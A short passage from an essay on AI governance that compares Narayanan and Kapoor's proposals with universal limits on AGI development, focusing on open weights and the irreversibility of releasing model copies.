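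Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would work alongside universal rules. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger computer security would be useful whether or not governments limited AGI development. The two approaches conflict mainly over open weights and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading powerful AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading it cautiously for now, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. But a government that changed its mind could restrict only future releases, because people would already have copies of earlier models.
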